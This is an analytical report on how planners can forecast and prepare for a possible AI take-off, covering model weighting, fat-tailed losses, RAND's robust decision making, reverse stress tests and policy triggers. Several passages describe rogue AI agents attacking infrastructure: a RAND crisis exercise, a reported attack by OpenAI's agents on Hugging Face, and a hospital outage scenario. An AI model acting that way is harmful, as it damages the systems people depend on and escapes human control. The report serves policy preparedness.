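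### How to weight models

One way to calculate such a probability is to treat the choice of model as another uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster has two kinds of model, one in which AI speeds up AI research and one in which it doesn't. Let w be the probability that the feedback model is the better description of the world. Then

chance of take-off = w × chance with feedback + (1 − w) × chance without it

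If take-off has a 30% chance given feedback and none without it, a weight of 10% on the feedback model gives

0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.03

or 3%. A weight of 40% gives 12%. The second forecast is four times as high although neither model has changed. The table adds two other values for the chance of take-off given feedback.

| Weight on the feedback model | 15% chance given feedback | 30% chance given feedback | 60% chance given feedback |
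|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 12% | 24% |

A report that published only the 30% would omit the judgement about w, and a reader might take 30% as the overall forecast. Using only the other model would give zero, which reflects the forecaster's decision to exclude feedback more than any evidence against it.

Counting published models is a poor way to choose the weight. If ten models include feedback and two don't, weighting the models equally would give feedback a weight of 10/12, or 83%, and take-off a 25% chance. If the ten came from overlapping teams and differed only slightly, they could be treated as one family and the other two as another. Each family would then get a weight of 50%, and the chance of take-off would fall to 15%. Neither count shows which kind of model is right. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* proposes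 weighting climate scenarios on several criteria, including relevance, and letting users adjust the weights for different purposes.

Evidence can also change the weights. Suppose a forecaster gives the feedback model a 25% weight and then observes something that is twice as likely under that model as under the other. The odds move from 1:3 to 2:3, which raises the weight to 40%. But paths with and without acceleration can look almost the same at first, and data that both models predict equally well would leave the weight at 25%.

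METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is more informative, because a model without feedback could not produce that result. Anyone who trusts the estimate should give more weight to models with feedback. It is weaker evidence that a take-off is coming, since feedback can speed up research for a while and still be too weak to sustain the acceleration.

The weights also need to leave room for models that nobody has built. If a forecaster gives 40% to the feedback model, 50% to the other and 10% to something unknown, the known models contribute 12 percentage points to the chance of take-off. The unknown part could add between 0 and 10 points, for a total of 12% to 22%. The width of that range shows how much of the answer comes from ignorance about the structure.

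Morgan doubts that ever larger combinations of models will help. He sees little sense in making models more complex as uncertainty grows, and suggests using simpler models for more distant dates and, eventually, only basic physical limits. An AI forecaster might use a detailed model for the next two years and then rely on limits to chip production and electricity. Those limits would constrain compute, but they wouldn't show how much software could improve on the same chips.

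### Where AI differs from climate

Climate ensembles combine uncertainty about how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide with uncertainty about future emissions. The atmosphere's response follows physical laws, and researchers can test their models of it against more than a century of temperature records. Emissions depend on policy, prices and inventions. AI progress is much more like emissions, so the success of physical climate models is weak support for trusting a probability of take-off. The closest thing AI has to a physical constant may be the return to software research, and estimates of that return for AI range from well below 1 to well above it.

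AI progress also depends on fewer people than global emissions do. Emissions depend on billions of decisions about transport, heating and food, so one company's unusual choices usually make little difference. Only a handful of developers build the leading AI systems, and extreme outcomes are less likely to average out because one discovery or pause could noticeably change the pace for everyone.

Evidence about AI progress is also less open than evidence about the climate. Researchers can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use even if its government is secretive, but outsiders can't easily observe how much AI speeds up research inside a company. Anthropic withheld data from METR's report, and nothing closely comparable happens in the measurement of global temperatures.

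Many AI scenarios end in 2030, so researchers will soon be able to compare them with events, while climate researchers who write scenarios for 2100 will never see the outcome. But AI can also change faster than the climate. Power stations last for decades and warming depends on emissions that have built up over many years, so governments have some time to notice that a climate forecast is wrong, whereas a company can install better AI software on existing chips within days. AI progress might therefore leave the range of the forecasts while researchers are still collecting the data to update their scenario weights.

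## How can planners prepare for outcomes the scenarios may miss?

A planner can sometimes choose between two policies without knowing how likely a fast take-off is. Suppose a government has two plans for AI. Plan A makes small changes to existing arrangements, and Plan B also pays for specialist staff, backup systems and emergency exercises. The losses in the table are invented and include the cost of each plan.

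| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Plan B | 4 | 4 | 40 |

If slow and continued progress are equally likely and take-off has probability p, the expected losses are

Plan A: 1.5 × (1 − p) + 100 × p = 1.5 + 98.5p

Plan B: 4 × (1 − p) + 40 × p = 4 + 36p

The two plans have the same expected loss when p is 4%, and Plan B has the lower expected loss above that. In the earlier weighting example, a 10% weight on the model with AI feedback gave a 3% chance of take-off, which favours Plan A, while a 40% weight gave a 12% chance, which favours Plan B. The better choice switches from Plan A to Plan B at a weight of about 13%. Advisers who disagree about whether the chance of take-off is 10% or 50% can still agree on Plan B.

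Planners can also compare the plans by regret, which doesn't require probabilities. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much more it loses than the best plan for that scenario. Plan B's largest regret is 3, under slow progress, while Plan A's is 60, under take-off. A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret therefore picks Plan B.

But that result depends on which scenarios are in the set. If a workshop rejects take-off as implausible, Plan A loses less in both remaining scenarios, so planners have no reason to pay for Plan B.

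Minimising regret can also give an extreme scenario too much influence. If Plan B reduced the take-off loss only to 96, Plan A's largest regret would be 4. That is still more than Plan B's, so planners using this rule would choose Plan B. But Plan B would have the lower expected loss only if the probability of take-off were above 38%.

### How much can a remote catastrophe matter?

The loss from take-off is at most 100 units in this example, but the losses from a real one might have no clear upper limit. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that in such cases the most extreme outcomes can account for most of the expected loss, even though each is very unlikely.

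His argument concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of a loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows. The table shows why the speed of that fall matters. The first row is a 1% chance of losing 100 units, and the loss in each later row is ten times the one above it. The columns show how much each loss adds to the expected loss if it is a hundredth, a tenth or a fifth as likely as the loss above it.

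| Loss | A hundredth as likely | A tenth as likely | A fifth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 8 |
| Total so far | 1.11 | 4 | 15 |

An analyst who considered only the loss of 100 would miss 10% of the total in the left column and 93% of the total in the right column. With more rows, the totals in the middle and right columns would grow without limit.

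A Monte Carlo simulation can miss these losses too. In the middle column, a loss of 10,000 has a probability of one in 10,000, so more than a third of ensembles with 10,000 runs would not contain it. Weitzman concludes that no one should trust a simulation unless it covers outcomes very far into the tail, and that cut-offs for small probabilities are arbitrary.

Fat tails can arise solely because researchers have few observations from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary. They have to allow for the true spread being much larger than the data suggest, which makes extreme outcomes more likely in the forecast. New data does little to correct this because extreme events are rare. Weitzman formalized this in his "dismal theorem". In his model, a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption has infinite value today unless the analyst sets a limit on how bad a catastrophe could be.

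In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus replied that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He set out these conditions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). For the theorem to hold, a fat tail's probabilities must also fall slowly compared with the growth in harm. The left-hand column of the table has a fat tail by Weitzman's definition, yet its total never reaches 1.12.

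The theorem also assumes that the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus objects that a society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of impact.

One study measured how fat the tail of real disasters is, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail was not fat enough to produce an infinite result at the levels of risk aversion that economists normally observe. It looked fatter among falls of more than 70%, though the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of the largest falls, so this history is weak evidence about harm from AI.

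Nordhaus also observes that the theorem contains no policies, which matters more for planners. An outcome can account for most of the expected loss without affecting the choice of plan. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster in which both plans lose a million units. This adds 1,000 units to each plan's expected loss, far more than everything else, but it doesn't change which plan is better. But if Plan B reduced the loss from that disaster by just 1%, its expected loss would fall by 10 units, four times the extra 2.5 it loses on average without a take-off.

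In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that his main ideas do not depend on his particular mathematics. He noted that standard climate analyses take a formula for the damage from mild warming and extend it to extreme warming, but other formulas fit the mild cases equally well and give enormously different results for the extreme ones. An estimate of the damage from an AI take-off based on past job losses or cyberattacks would have the same weakness.

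Nordhaus agrees that tail events sometimes matter a great deal, and he describes a practical way to check whether they do. An analyst works out how far from a fault people should build, considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then repeats the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The analyst can safely ignore rarer earthquakes if the recommended distance soon stops changing, but no cut-off is safe if it keeps growing. AI planners could likewise add increasingly extreme take-offs to their scenarios and see whether their choice of plan stops changing.

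### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making lets people compare plans before they agree on probabilities. Analysts start with a plan, run a model on hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for the conditions in which the plan fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the research organisation RAND did this for a water agency in Southern California.

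The first step was to frame the decision. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's 2005 plan was to meet rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, but it did not account for climate change. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

RAND built a computer model and tested the plan in 200 possible futures up to 2030. These differed in climate, the cost of imported water, the use of water-saving technology and how well the agency carried out its plan. The plan failed in about 120 of them, but this does not mean it had a 60% chance of failing. In workshops, RAND used charts of the model's results to discuss goals, the main uncertainties and possible responses with the agency's managers and constituents.

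The next step was scenario discovery, a statistical search for what the failures have in common. Three of the six uncertain factors together led to high costs: rain and snow declined by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into underground reservoirs declined by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan performed reasonably well.

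Knowing this, the agency compared revised plans.

| Version of the plan | Failures in 200 futures |
|---|---|
| Original plan from 2005 | About 120 |
| Original plan, with a check every five years and corrections if needed | About 30 |
| Plan with checks, more recycling and more storage of surplus water | 25 |

The agency chose the version with 25 failures. Another version that included every proposed improvement removed almost all of the failures but would have been harder to carry out. Most of the gain came from regular checks and corrections, which didn't require a better climate forecast. The counts come from simulated futures, though, and RAND was reporting on the success of its own method.

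Another RAND analysis shows how a single fixed assumption can determine a conclusion. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government promised to help insurers pay claims from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress debated renewing the programme in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the programme, Congress would not compensate uninsured property owners after an attack.

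RAND varied the assumed level of compensation from none to full, along with 16 other inputs. The programme saved taxpayers money at almost any level above zero. By assuming no compensation, the agencies had in effect removed the futures that favoured renewal. A workshop would do the same if it removed take-off before comparing Plans A and B.

### What would make an AI plan fail?

The same search works on a very small model of AI progress. In the growth equation for software research, the time to a thousandfold improvement depends on the return to research, r, and the length of the first doubling. Suppose a government needs 24 months to hire and train AI inspectors, and its plan fails if software improves a thousandfold before they are ready. The table shows how many months the improvement takes in 21 futures.

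| r | First doubling takes 6 months | First doubling takes 3 months | First doubling takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 449 | 225 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 121 | 61 | 20 (fails) |
| 0.95 | 70 | 35 | 12 (fails) |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 (fails) |
| 1.05 | 52 | 26 | 9 (fails) |
| 1.2 | 35 | 17 (fails) | 6 (fails) |
| 2 | 12 (fails) | 6 (fails) | 2 (fails) |

The plan fails in nine futures. Six of them have r above 1, the condition for accelerating progress, but so do three futures where the plan works. The first doubling takes one month in six of the failures too, but in only one future where the plan works. For this plan, officials should therefore watch the current speed of progress at least as closely as evidence about r.

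A computer can do this for thousands of runs and dozens of inputs. One common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes a slice of runs in which the plan mostly succeeds, until most of the remaining runs are failures. If it removes too much, the description becomes more precise but misses many of the failures.

All 21 futures come from one equation. None includes a stolen model, a government pause or a shortage of data, so the search can't show whether the plan would still work if one of them happened.

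### Starting from the failure

Reverse stress tests can help planners find causes that a model leaves out. ACT Wiki, a reference site for corporate treasurers, explains in *Reverse stress test* that a company starts with its own failure and identifies circumstances that could lead to it. In an ordinary stress test, the company changes the circumstances and works out the result.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, requires them to run reverse stress tests. Under the PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015), a bank has to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk is unacceptably high, the bank must act to prevent or reduce it. According to PRA guidance (2023), the tests are meant to make firms more aware of weaknesses in their business models.

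A health ministry could start planning from a failure, such as hospitals losing their computer systems for a week. Rogue AI agents might cause it, but so might criminals using a downloadable model, or a faulty update to an AI system that many hospitals share. A collapse in AI investment, which belongs to the slow tail, could also cause it by bankrupting the company that hosts the hospitals' data. Paper records and spare equipment would help in all of these cases, and probably in others that nobody had listed.

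The method still relies on people to think of the failure. A ministry that worried only about cyberattacks might never ask what would happen if doctors trusted an AI system so much that they stopped noticing its mistakes.

### RAND's triggers for AI

An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, what evidence to watch (the signpost) and what level of that evidence should prompt a change of course (the trigger). For the water agency, the signpost was the gap between projected supply and demand, and the trigger was a gap size chosen in advance.

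In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend policy triggers that would require officials to revise plans that assume slow AI progress. One trigger is AI that can complete multi-week software projects without human help. Another is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. They also recommend tracking how well AI reasons about unfamiliar problems, its economic effects, spending on compute, and capabilities that matter for national security.

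According to the review, language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. The review recommends that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, so its use of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is awkward. Readers can still judge the recommendations on their merits, but should be cautious about treating the review as independent support for the literature it summarises.

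Sarma and colleagues don't want triggers to set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. Officials also can't know in advance what response will be needed. The objection is fair, but a trigger with no agreed consequence is easy to ignore. A government could instead commit to a review within two weeks of a trigger, name the officials responsible, and leave the response open.

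Different policies also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should take effect when AI first demonstrates a dangerous capability, because by the time companies sell the system it would be too late. Governments can base help for workers on actual job losses, but they need years to set up retraining programmes and expand unemployment insurance, so they have to start preparing before the losses appear.

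They also recommend investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. Yet they warn that many of these preparations might not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right, so the investments don't cover part of the fast tail. For example, a four-year training course for inspectors would not help if take-off started next year, but an agreement to borrow university researchers in an emergency might.

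### Rehearsing a crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a RAND exercise on one such emergency. In four separate sessions, participants played senior US national security officials and advised the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else, so they put a high priority on identifying the attacker quickly. Many thought current capabilities would be inadequate, and that if the attack did come from rogue AI, it might have spread too far for any effective response. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan before a crisis began.

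Resilient infrastructure has an advantage over the other preparations because it also helps against an attacker that nobody included in the exercise. A power company with offline backups, for example, can restore its systems without knowing who attacked it.

RAND's four sessions with the same scenario can reveal decisions that officials are not ready to make, but they cannot show how likely the attack in the scenario is. Less than a year after RAND published the exercise, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though on a much smaller scale than in the scenario.

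### Could a computer model test AI policies?

A proposal published in 2026 would apply robust decision making to AI governance. It calls for an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks could adapt the model to find where their policies fail. The result of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, would depend on what happens to the island's chip factories, whether the US has stockpiled chips and how other governments react. Four possible fates for the factories, two levels of stockpiles and three reactions from Europe already make 24 cases.

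The proposal's author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and no finished model of this kind appears to have come out since. *GATE* and the AI Futures Project's model could supply some of the parts, but they are about how AI might develop, so an analyst would have to add government policies and ways those policies could fail.

Building the model would also create new risks. If many think tanks used the same one, a mistake in it could make all their plans fail together. AI companies could use an open-source version to predict what the think tanks would do. A government would still need reverse stress tests to look for causes the model's designers missed. It would also need some staff and money not committed to any particular scenario.

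### When warnings come late or prove false

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. The water agency could check its plan every five years because water supplies usually change slowly. An 18-month AI take-off could start and finish between two such checks. Sarma and colleagues say that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI emerged in the late 2020s.

Their software trigger might also come too late. In May 2026, METR reported a record of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. Assuming "several weeks" means at least 80 working hours, AI would reach that threshold in late 2027 if the record doubled every four months, or early 2029 if it doubled every seven. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, AI would probably overtake the best human researchers before 2028. METR also couldn't confirm that AI had reached 80 hours with its current tasks,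 because its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

The research trigger could come sooner. If the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads kept rising in a straight line from its August level of 26%, it would pass 50% in about February 2027, or by the end of October 2026 if it followed an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. Officials would also have to decide whether work that AI leads under human supervision counts as "substantially automated", which could take months of argument.

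Adding a Plan C shows how late warnings and false alarms increase losses. Under this plan, the government starts with Plan A, loses one extra unit to monitoring, and switches to Plan B if a trigger fires. A timely warning limits the take-off loss to 41 units, while a late one leaves it at 101. After a false alarm, the government loses 5 units, including the loss from switching to Plan B unnecessarily.

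Suppose take-off has a 12% chance, and false alarms occur in 20% of the futures without one. Plan C then has a lower expected loss than Plan A if warnings arrive in time for more than 20% of take-offs, but Plan C beats Plan B only if warnings arrive in time for more than 89%. A government that doubts it would get such reliable warnings should start its slowest preparations now.

Even a good trigger could produce more false alarms than correct ones. If it fired in time for 90% of take-offs, about three in five of its alarms would be false. If take-off had only a 3% chance, nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. After several false alarms, ministers might ignore the next one, and companies that had paid for emergency safeguards might resist another request.

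Preparation has other drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone ever knowing it was possible. They add that planners could use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending.

Governments can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching their response to the strength of the evidence. An early trigger might lead to weekly monitoring and a call to the companies involved, which would cause little disruption if the alarm proved false. Governments could delay emergency restrictions on training until the evidence is stronger, but the restrictions might then come too late.

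How officials explain a warning also matters. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that using predictions to guide policy under deep uncertainty can undermine trust. A minister who announces that take-off has begun will lose credibility if progress slows a month later. Announcing instead that AI has passed a level that requires closer checks will leave the minister with much less to retract.
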